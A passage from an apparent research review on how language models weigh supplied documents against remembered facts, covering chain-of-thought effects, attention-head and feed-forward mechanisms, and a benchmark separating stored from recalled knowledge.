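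The reasoning model o1 was a partial exception. Given irrelevant text and the neutral instruction, it answered "unknown" to only 6.1% of questions, far fewer than any other model. But this again compares different models, and each had its own set of questions because Cheng and colleagues kept only facts that the model knew.

### Explanations supplied with the passage

Reasoning can also come from the prompt. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) added explanations to passages that contradicted what a model recalled. One passage is about the village of Kodimunai, where most people work in fishing according to the model's memory. In the short version, many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and trading. The longer version gives rising education levels and better links to cities as possible reasons.

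Sun and colleagues then gave the models different tasks using the same passages. In the text-only task, the model had to answer from the passage and ignore its own beliefs. In the memory-only task, it had to ignore the passage. These are the percentages of correct answers, without → with the explanation:

| Model | Text-only task | Memory-only task |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 → 42.2 | 18.4 → 6.4 |
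| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 → 47.2 | 11.9 → 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 → 20.2 | 31.6 → 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 → 57.4 | 48.5 → 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 25.7 → 4.1 |

The explanation made the models follow the passage more, whether or not the task required it. It improved the text-only results for four of the five models and worsened the memory-only results for all five. OLMo2-7B, the exception on the text-only task, had by far the smallest test set, with 177 questions.

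An explanation also makes a passage longer, so Sun and colleagues repeated the short passage until it was about as long as the explained version. In the text-only task, repetition worked about as well as the explanation, or better. Explanations may therefore work partly because they state the same answer more than once, and not only because of the quality of the argument. The paper is inconsistent about whether repetition harms memory tasks. The introduction describes it as harmful, but in the results section Sun and colleagues write that the models were not overly distracted by it.

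The plausibility of the passage also affected accuracy. On the memory-only task, which told models to ignore the passage, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage offered an implausible alternative, and 33.7% when the alternative was plausible. A believable passage can therefore easily mislead even a capable model.

The researchers supplied these explanations, and every one supported the passage's answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its own reasoning, which may support the passage's answer, the answer it recalls, or neither. The results suggest that reasons already in the context can influence the answer, but they don't show which reasons a model would write.

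Sun and colleagues also found a problem with using language models to grade this kind of test. They asked GPT-4o to judge 50 answers against reference answers, whether or not the references were true. In one case, a model had correctly repeated a passage's advice on toothache, which included applying motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Agreement between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. A grader like this could make a model look less faithful to false passages than it is.

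### The same model with thinking on and off

In comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off, thinking helps most clearly on long texts in which facts keep changing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, revealed a text in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and asked the same questions after each piece. If a story moves a key from the kitchen to the garden, for instance, the correct answer to "Where is the key?" changes. Each question's correct answer changed 4.7 times on average.

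On the synthetic version of this test, thinking raised accuracy from 35.8% to 43.6% for Qwen3-30B, from 43.2% to 56.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 42.9% to 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models improved on every type of question. The two Gemini models gained only 3 to 4 points on tracking a fact, but 11 to 22 points on questions that required counting, comparing or linking facts. Kim and colleagues found that thinking made the models quicker to adopt real changes and less likely to change an answer without reason. Many errors remained, however, and some models still updated too readily while others updated too slowly.

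This is good evidence that reasoning helps a model use supplied text, but it doesn't show what happens when the text conflicts with the model's memory. The story is invented, so the model has no stored answer to a question about it, and the conflict is between an earlier part of the text and a later one.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested a wider range of skills in settings where software can calculate the right answer. These settings include chess and a gridworld, which is a simple map with rooms, objects and hazards such as fire. Reading questions are about the current map or board, tracking questions depend on earlier events, and prediction questions are about what an action would lead to. The table shows error rates in per cent, with thinking off → on. The chess results are for prompts without a misleading description of the board.

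| Setting | Model | Reading | Tracking | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 → 1.1 | 5.0 → 6.2 | 19.7 → 24.0 |
| Gridworld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 20.1 → 25.2 |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 → 10.7 | 31.3 → 8.3 | 49.0 → 44.0 |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0 → 22.7 | 29.2 → 2.1 | 50.0 → 48.0 |
| Chess | GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3 → 7.3 | 83.3 → 75.0 | 52.0 → 13.0 |
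| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 47.3 → 0.0 | 85.4 → 0.0 | 43.0 → 1.0 |

Thinking reduced reading errors in every case. In the gridworld, it increased prediction errors by 4 to 5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate events, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Thinking does not always increase prediction errors, however. In chess, it reduced them for all four models, slightly for the Claude models and greatly for the GPT models.

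Some prompts in the chess test also included a one-line description of the position, in a standard notation called FEN, that contradicted the supplied board because two pieces were swapped. With thinking on, adding this description raised the overall error rate from 0.3% to 4.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 19.8% to 26.1% for Sonnet. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 went from 48.3% to 48.9%, and Sonnet stayed at 39.7%. Thinking may have led the models to use the description more. But without thinking, they already made so many mistakes that the description had fewer correct answers to affect. Even with the misleading description, both models made fewer errors with thinking on than with it off.

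A third setting used long logs from software tasks, including questions that the log could not settle. Sonnet improved on every type of question as its reasoning increased, with overall accuracy going from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 also improved overall, but on the questions where it should have answered "cannot determine", three of its four reasoning settings did worse than no reasoning. The remaining setting gave the best result. More reasoning can thus help a model use a text without reliably helping it notice what the text leaves out. (Comparisons between different models in this setting are less informative, because thinking models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256.)

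A model may also need to notice that a source is unreliable. In Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, the researchers gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, sometimes described a sound method and sometimes added statistics. Some of those statistics were impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from only 2,400 accounts. The researchers measured the analyst's influence as:

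influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The analyst's influence is 0 if the model's answer matches the others' average and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure. If the analyst says 75%, the others average 46% and the model answers 60%, the influence is 14/29, or 0.48.

An analyst whom nobody else supported had more influence when they described a sound method with valid statistics. Thinking made this increase larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.53, compared with 0.48 without thinking), Claude Opus 4.5 (0.50 and 0.48) and Qwen3 32B (0.24 and 0.11), and slightly smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.33 and 0.35). For Qwen, the larger increase came mainly from giving less weight to an analyst who described no method, which is arguably an improvement.

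Thinking did not help the models discount impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley report that, with and without thinking, these had almost the same influence as valid ones, with a gap of no more than 0.03 for any model. A baseline elsewhere in the paper gives a gap of 0.08 for Sonnet, which is still small. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku had the knowledge needed to detect the error, since they identified the impossible interval every time they were asked to review the analyst's claim on its own. In the group chat, Sonnet questioned the interval in 29% of its reasoning traces, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those.

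Telling the models to check the statistics made some of them more sceptical, but often of valid statistics too. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective judgement. Their figures for Opus are a little more encouraging, since the instruction reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05.

This experiment tests knowledge conflict only indirectly, because its sources disagree with one another about a company or disease that the model knows nothing about. The only relevant knowledge the models have from memory is general knowledge of statistics, which they could recall but often did not apply.

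### Which differences explain the results?

The results disagree partly because they come from different measures. The share of an answer that comes from the passage can rise while the answer covers less of the passage, as happened with Tao and colleagues' step-by-step prompt. That share can also fall because the model adds true information. Accuracy on questions about the text is a separate measure, and thinking mostly improved it.

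The effect also depends on what the reasoning steps contain. Steps that locate and combine facts in the supplied text make the answer follow it more closely, while steps that state what the model remembers can make the answer depart from it, as Speak Out Loud did. "Think step by step" doesn't specify either kind, so its effect probably depends on the question and on how the model interprets the task.

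These differences don't explain why thinking increased prediction errors in the gridworld but reduced them in chess, or why its effect on abstention varied with the amount of reasoning. The main question about knowledge conflict also remains open, because none of the on/off tests above set a passage against a fact that the model had already shown it remembered. We can't tell from them whether switching on thinking would make "Paris" or "Cape Town" the more likely answer when a false document places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town.

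| Task and study | What changed | Measure | Result | What explains it, or remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a topic from a passage (Tao and colleagues) | Reasoning models instead of ordinary ones | Share of the answer from the passage | Lower | Longer answers may explain it; the models also differ in other ways |
| Same task, Llama 3.2 90B | Step-by-step prompt | Share from the passage; coverage of the passage | Share higher, coverage lower | Shorter answers explain both |
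| Known facts with other text present (Cheng and colleagues) | Instruction to write down own knowledge | Use of memory | Higher | The steps call for recall; reasoning was on throughout |
| Plausible text that contradicts memory (Sun and colleagues) | Supplied explanation | Accuracy on text-only and memory-only tasks | Mostly higher on text-only, lower on memory-only | The explanation favours the passage; a model's own reasoning may not |
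| Changing facts in a long text (Kim and colleagues) | Thinking on | Accuracy | Higher | Steps help combine facts; no conflict with memory |
| Gridworld (Liu and colleagues) | Thinking on | Errors in reading and prediction | Fewer in reading, more in prediction | The increase in prediction errors remains unexplained |
| Chess (Liu and colleagues) | Thinking on | Errors in reading and prediction | Fewer in both | The contrast with the gridworld remains unexplained |
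| Sources that disagree (Pradhan and Goley) | Thinking on | Influence of impossible statistics compared with valid ones | Nearly equal in both modes | Models have the knowledge to spot the problem but rarely act on it |

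## What happens inside a model when memory and supplied text compete?

A remembered fact and a supplied fact both affect the answer by raising the score of a candidate next token. When they disagree, they raise the scores of different tokens, and the result depends on which score rises more. Researchers have found some of the components responsible, mostly in small models that answer immediately. Few have studied what changes when a model reasons first.

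### How two answers gain score

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" The answer in the text, "Rome", conflicts with the one in the model's memory, "Paris".

The models in these studies are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and every layer adds to it:

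new hidden state = old hidden state + output of attention heads + output of feed-forward layer

While attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward layer works on one token at a time and behaves somewhat like a lookup table. If the hidden state matches a stored pattern, the layer adds the information that goes with it, so at the token "France" it can add facts about France. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. For two candidates:

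P(Rome) / P(Paris) = e^(score of Rome − score of Paris)

If "Rome" scores 5 and "Paris" scores 4, "Rome" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Paris". If another attention head then adds 2 to the score of "Paris", "Paris" becomes about 2.7 times as likely as "Rome", even though the score of "Rome" hasn't changed.

Jin and colleagues traced the process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by switching off parts of each model and measuring how the answer's probability changed. They found three stages:

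1. In the early layers, feed-forward layers add information to the tokens of the prompt.
2. The final token then collects the question, first the relation ("capital of") and then the subject ("France").
3. In the middle and late layers, attention heads bring candidate answers to the final token.

The answer "Rome" comes from that word in the supplied sentence, while "Paris" comes largely from "France" in the same sentence and partly from "France" in the question. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking its access to "Rome" made the remembered answer more likely, and blocking its access to the first "France" made it less likely. A false sentence can therefore help a model recall the true answer by naming the subject.

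### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues ranked the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL by their importance to remembered answers and to answers supplied in the text, then examined the top 5%. The heads they call memory heads mostly brought in the remembered answer, while context heads mostly brought in the supplied one.

Across eight models, removing the attention heads that worked against memory raised the average share of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing those that worked against the text raised the share of supplied answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Instructions were less dependable in these older models. When GPT-2 XL was told to use its memory, its share of remembered answers fell from 59.2% to 12.5%.

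Jin and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of head might have mutually exclusive roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that they do not. Working mainly with Gemma-2b, they compared a single false sentence with a coherent paragraph supporting the same false answer. They then removed individual heads and measured the change in each answer's probability. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the supplied answer's probability in the single-sentence test, with the change in percentage points:

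| Head removed | Supplied answer, single sentence | Supplied answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | up 18 | up 4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | up 16 | up 8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | up 13 | down 17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | up 11 | down 13 |

The remembered answer's probability always moved the other way, by 3 to 9 points. With the sentence, all four heads favoured memory, since removing them helped the text. With the paragraph, two of them favoured the text. (The paper calls all four "context heads", which is the reverse of what Jin and colleagues' definition would suggest, but the change of role is the same under either name.)

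Removing several heads at once also had unexpected effects. In the paragraph test, removing the most helpful head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later layers, which can change what they do.

Li and colleagues also explain how one head can serve both sources. In a simplified two-layer model, training on fact recall and on copying can produce a second-layer head that does both. It attends to the subject with strength C₂ and adds the associated fact with strength C₄. It also attends to the token it should copy, with strength C₁, and adds that token with strength C₃. The remembered answer wins if:

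e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄

Attention weights come from an exponential formula, so the attention strengths appear as exponents, and small changes in them can reverse the result. This shows that shared heads can arise from ordinary training, though real models have many more heads and layers.

Their own steering method accounts for shared heads. It runs the model once to record the outputs of selected heads, then runs it again, adding scaled copies of those outputs. In the paragraph test, this raised Gemma's average accuracy on the true facts from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 42.4% for Jin and colleagues' method. It selected the heads using only four examples.

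Whether a model answers from memory or from the supplied text also depends on how the prompt is worded. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, tested 31 models and found that changing only the form of the question could change the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, one such change was replacing an ordinary question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Replacing a single false sentence with a coherent passage made every model more likely to give the supplied answer. Testing a model with one prompt therefore can't establish a general preference for memory or supplied text.

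### Can feed-forward layers overwrite the text?

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, removing late feed-forward layers had little or no effect. Other researchers attribute a larger role to these layers when a model contradicts an accurate document it was given.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied answers that Llama2-7B-chat wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked the hallucinations in these answers. The researchers compared the model's predicted next token just before and after each feed-forward layer, and found that late layers changed the prediction more in hallucinated answers than in truthful ones. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 used the document more in truthful answers. The researchers concluded that the heads usually found the right information but the model lost it while writing.

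Researchers tested for a causal effect by amplifying the suspect feed-forward layers and adding noise to the heads that copy from the text. Each change disrupted truthful answers more than the same change to other layers or heads. This is reasonable evidence that late feed-forward layers can push a model away from a document. However, the measure counts any change in the prediction as "parametric knowledge", including changes unrelated to facts, such as grammatical ones.

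Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, found a similar pattern in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. More neurons were active in feed-forward layers 20 to 29 when an answer contradicted the passage, and suppressing the layers with the largest difference made such answers less likely. This evidence is weaker, partly because the researchers compared the altered model only with the unaltered one, so suppressing other layers might have had the same effect. In addition, the contradictory answers were ones the model had given without the passage, so the extra activity could accompany wrong answers in general.

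The results may be compatible, because a late layer could contribute little to a simple answer about a capital but still override the supplied text when it is unusually active. It is also unclear how much of a model's knowledge these layers hold. Augenstein reports that removing most feed-forward neurons did not significantly change predictions, and suggests that attention weights may store knowledge too. Some neurons may also affect copying directly, as *MemoReason* (2026) describes work by Tighidet and colleagues in which "entropy neurons" suppressed copying from the context.

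### What happens during step-by-step reasoning?

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, examined chain-of-thought prompting itself. They gave Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures, such as "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus." The model had to decide whether Max is bright. The prompt included worked examples and "Let's think step by step", and they divided the expected reasoning into ten small steps.

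For each attention head, they looked at which next token its output most favoured at each point in the text, and checked whether that pair of tokens occurred in the prompt:

context-abidance score = positions where the pair occurs in the prompt / all positions checked

For instance, if a head favours "tumpuses" after "are", that position counts towards its score because the prompt contains "are tumpuses". A head that does this at 30 of 100 positions scores 0.3. The creatures are invented, so the model is unlikely to have learned such word pairs in training.

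Scores were low in the early layers and rose after the 16th, about halfway through the model. The heads that wrote the answer to each step also appeared only from about that layer onward. The model relied mainly on word associations from training in the first half of its layers and on the prompt in the second half.

This shift occurs across the network's layers, not over the course of the reasoning. The model runs through all its layers for every token, so the shift happens again each time it produces one. Dutta and colleagues had no comparison in which the model answered directly, so their finding doesn't show that chain-of-thought prompting causes the shift. They found the same pattern in all ten steps and concluded that it is built into the model. Fouilhé and colleagues found something similar without any reasoning. In their tests on real capitals, the scores of the remembered and supplied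 answers differed clearly only in the second half of the network.

The puzzles also involve no knowledge conflict, since the model has no stored facts about lempuses. With real facts, Jin and colleagues found memory heads in the middle and late layers too, so Dutta and colleagues' result doesn't mean that late layers always rely on the supplied text over memory.

Their analysis of where the answers come from is more relevant to prompting. Some attention heads took the answer from the question, some from the worked examples and some from the reasoning the model had already written. This written reasoning mattered most in steps that combined two earlier statements. The model therefore used its own reasoning as input, although it could also reach the answer without it.

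Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, compared chain-of-thought prompting with ordinary prompting. They identified two directions in a model's hidden states, one associated with answers from memory and one with answers from the supplied text, and measured how strongly the final answer aligned with each. In Llama-3.1-8B, chain-of-thought prompting left alignment with the text about the same on all four datasets. It reduced alignment with memory on every dataset except OpenBookQA, a set of commonsense questions.

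This could mean that reasoning makes a model rely less on memory. But the model could also recall a fact in its trace and then copy it into the answer, and a measurement at the final answer could count that copying as use of the text.

Training a model to reason may also change how much it relies on memory rather than supplied text, even before it writes any reasoning. Fouilhé and colleagues tested three versions of the Ministral-3 models. The reasoning version gave the remembered answer 5 points less often than the base version on average, and the instruction-following version gave it 21 points more often. The test allowed at most ten tokens of output, so a long reasoning trace can't explain the difference.

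### When the prompt contains the model's own answer

In one experiment, Jin and colleagues also put the remembered answer in the prompt, with one sentence giving the correct capital and the next giving a false one. GPT-2 XL chose the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in their main test, which included only the false sentence. It also copied that answer from the prompt, whereas in the main test it retrieved it using the country's name. A recalled fact may have more influence once it is written down. However, the researchers wrote the correct sentence, not the model, and the model did no reasoning.

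In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The study distinguishes three situations. In the first, the model sees only a false sentence and the question. In the second, it answers the question before seeing the false sentence. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to use.

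The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer in the first two situations. The obscure and familiar groups contain up to 150 questions each, sorted by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Model | Text alone: obscure | Text alone: familiar | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
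| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When given only the text, most models almost always followed it. When the conversation also included their own earlier answer, the familiarity of the fact mattered much more for Claude, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, while Gemini hardly changed. In this setup, Llama followed the text for 84.6% of obscure facts but only 53.8% of familiar ones. The earlier answer doesn't explain the whole gap, because Llama was already less likely to follow the text on familiar facts when it hadn't answered first.

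In another version, the user's message reported the earlier answer ("You said…") instead of showing it as the model's own earlier turn. GPT-5.5 followed the false text 98.2% of the time in this version, compared with 84.0% when the answer had its own turn, and Claude followed it 94.2% of the time, compared with 85.1%. This might mean that models give more weight to what they have written themselves. But only the version with a separate turn included the words "New source disagrees", which could have made the models less likely to follow the false text.

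The study is small, with one author and one dataset, and its false sentences are artificial and sometimes absurd, such as one that names an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Without the text, the models' accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 62.0%, so many of their own answers were wrong too. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of the conversations where it had answered first, so part of its apparent resistance was hedging.

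The third situation had the largest effects. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time and DeepSeek 70.8%. The earlier answer therefore matters most when the prompt doesn't specify which source to use.

### Does reasoning strengthen memory by writing it down?

These results suggest that when a model reasons, it may write recalled information into the context, where attention heads can copy it as they would copy a supplied sentence. Both the model's weights and its reasoning trace would then support the recalled answer. If so, reasoning would favour memory when the trace states the recalled answer, and could favour the supplied text when the trace restates the document.

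None of these experiments tests the hypothesis directly. Cheng and colleagues' results with the Speak Out Loud instruction, which had models write down what they knew, are consistent with it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) is also consistent with it, reporting that models were less willing to change an answer when they could see it in the context. A follow-up experiment in that paper counted against the explanation that models simply favor anything in the context over memory.

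When a model reasons over a document that contains a false claim, it has already read the claim, which may influence what it recalls. An answer given before the document arrives can't be influenced in this way. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind* (2026) compares models with thinking on and off when a document conflicts with what they know. In its multi-turn tests, however, the model answers the question before it sees the document, so its belief is already in the context whether or not it then reasons.

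A direct test would use an open model whose thinking mode can be switched on and off. Researchers would first ask it each question several times without a document and keep the facts it recalled consistently. They would then add a plausible false document and insert a short trace before the final answer. For the document that places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, the traces might be:

| Inserted trace | What it tests |
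|---|---|
| "I remember that Paris hosted the 2024 Games." | Stating the remembered belief |
| A sentence about how cities bid for the Games | Extra text alone |
| "Paris is a city on the Seine." | Mentioning the answer without claiming it |
| "I remember that Los Angeles hosted the 2024 Games." | Copying any answer in the trace |
| "The document says Cape Town hosted the 2024 Games." | Restating the supplied text |

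The traces should be about the same length. The main measure would be the balance between the two answers:

balance = log P(Paris) − log P(Cape Town)

Suppose the probabilities of "Paris" and "Cape Town" are 0.25 and 0.50 after the sentence about bidding, and 0.60 and 0.30 after the stated belief. The log ratio of "Paris" to "Cape Town" rises from −0.69 to +0.69, so stating the belief raises it by 1.39 beyond the effect of extra text. If mentioning Paris had the same effect, the belief would not matter. If the Los Angeles trace made "Los Angeles" as likely as the stated belief makes "Paris", the model would be copying whatever the trace said, with little help from memory.

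The inserted traces would show only what a stated belief can do, so the researchers would also need traces that the model writes itself. They would turn thinking on, remove any sentence stating the remembered answer and have the model answer again from the edited trace. For comparison, they would remove a different sentence of similar length. *LIFT* (2025) uses a suitable measure of the effect of changing one step:

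effect of a step = log P(answer | question, original trace) − log P(answer | question, edited trace)

Here, the question would include the false document. Because wording matters so much, the test would need several forms of each question and both short and long documents.

The hypothesis predicts that thinking will favour memory mainly when the trace states the remembered answer, and that removing those statements will remove most of the advantage over having thinking turned off. If the advantage remained with all of them removed, something else about reasoning would have to explain it.

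## Are wrong factual answers missing knowledge or failed recall?

Many wrong factual answers are failures of recall, at least when a large model answers questions about facts from Wikipedia. But accuracy alone isn't enough to tell failed recall from missing knowledge. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One has stored 60 of the facts and recalls them all, while the other has stored all 100 and recalls only 60. Better recall could raise the second model's score to 100. The first would have to work out the other 40 answers from related facts, or guess. So how much reasoning can help depends on what the model has stored.

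### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) built a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate missing knowledge from failed recall. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. They tested 13 models with thinking on and off, and collected eight answers to each question. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 models have no thinking mode, so for these models "thinking" means a chain-of-thought prompt.

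The researchers test whether a model has stored a fact, which they call encoding, by recreating the conditions in which the model probably learned it. One task gives the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and has the model continue it. The other gives the model the same text followed by a question. Neither task allows thinking, so that the model can't reason its way to the answer.

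Four closed-book questions then test whether the model knows the fact. In the two direct questions, the answer is the item that comes second in the Wikipedia text. In the two reverse questions, it is the item that comes first. Each pair has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one that is more conversational. The definitions are:

grade of a question = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers)

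encoded = grade above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks

known = grade above 0.5 on all four closed-book questions

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. The formula leaves out answers that Gemini labelled partially correct, unattempted or impossible to verify. Gemini agreed with a GPT-5-based grader on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The counts below are invented to show how the classification works.

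| Task | Expected answer | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the Wikipedia text | Bobby Paterson | 7 of 8 | Not used |
| Question after the same text | Bobby Paterson | 6 of 8 | Not used |
| Direct question | Bobby Paterson | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Direct question, conversational | Bobby Paterson | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Reverse question | Love and Money | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
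| Reverse question, conversational | Love and Money | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

This model encodes the fact but doesn't know it without thinking, because it fails the reverse questions. With thinking, it passes all four. The fact therefore has the profile "recall with thinking". There are four other profiles:

- **Direct recall:** the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
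- **Encoding failure:** the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps by deriving it from other facts or guessing well.

### How much do models store but fail to recall?

The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
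|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini failed to recall 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. (Calderon and colleagues give the range for frontier models as 25% to 33% in one place and 26% to 34% in another.) With thinking, Gemini recalled 58% of the facts it had previously failed to recall, and GPT-5 recalled 64%. Across all the models trained to think, the range was 40% to 65%.

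Among the Gemma models, greater size mainly improved storage. Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model had more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. If it had a 90% chance of passing each task or question, independently of the others, it would count as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66%, a gap of 33 points even though all are equally hard. Results for the same fact are not independent, so this exaggerates the effect. Still, comparing one encoding task with one direct question would give a fairer estimate of how much the Wikipedia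 context helps.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common a fact is. For Gemini 3 Pro, they compared facts from the most viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least viewed fifth:

| Facts | Encoded | Recalled without thinking, if encoded | Added by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 99.5% | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
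| Rare | 94.5% | 63.3% | 20.1 points |

They conclude that models have stored most rare facts but struggle to recall them. But the one-of-two and four-of-four rules could produce much of this pattern. If a model had a 93% chance of passing each question about a popular fact and a 77% chance for a rare one, the same calculation would give encoding rates close to those in the table and an even wider gap in recall. The results show that rare facts are harder, but are weaker evidence that rarity affects recall more than storage.

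Thinking added more points for rare facts than for popular ones, partly because there were more failures to recover. It recovered 55% of the failures on rare facts and 73% of those on popular facts.

Reversed questions are also harder. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2.

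This resembles the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *The Reversal Curse* using invented celebrities. They trained GPT-3 on sentences that gave the description first, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and it then produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the training sentences gave the name first, it almost never did, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. For real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

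Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, because reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. But multiple choice may let a model answer a reversed question using the direct link. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can use the link from the band to Bobby Paterson, as stated in the Wikipedia text. A correct answer then wouldn't show that the model has also stored a link from Paterson to the band.

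Two other studies suggest that models may need to learn the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used training methods that let models answer in reverse. A fact and its reverse remained far apart inside the models, which is consistent with the two being stored separately. When training never required a model to predict the item that came first, reverse accuracy was 0%. The models were small, and most of the facts were invented. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved performance on reversed questions by also training models on reversed text, with names kept intact.

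WikiProfile's encoding tasks test only the original direction, so its "recall failures" can include facts for which the model never stored the reverse link. Thinking could still help in those cases if the model names several bands and checks which one Paterson helped to form.

### Three explanations for the gain from thinking

Calderon and colleagues consider three reasons why thinking might help with a single-hop question:

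| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking makes the answers more varied | A correct answer appears at least once more often, but answers don't become reliably correct | Models trained to think improved on both |
| The model infers the answer from other facts | Thinking helps even if the model hasn't encoded the fact | It recovered 40–65% of encoded facts and 5–20% of others |
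| Thinking helps the model retrieve the stored fact | Thinking helps only with encoded facts, and answers can become more reliable | Largely fits both results |

To test the first explanation, they estimated how often a model would reach different numbers of correct answers in eight new attempts. If a model gets a question right in two of eight attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in another eight is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, but the chance of at least seven is only about 0.04%. More varied answers could raise the chance of getting at least one right without making the model reliable.

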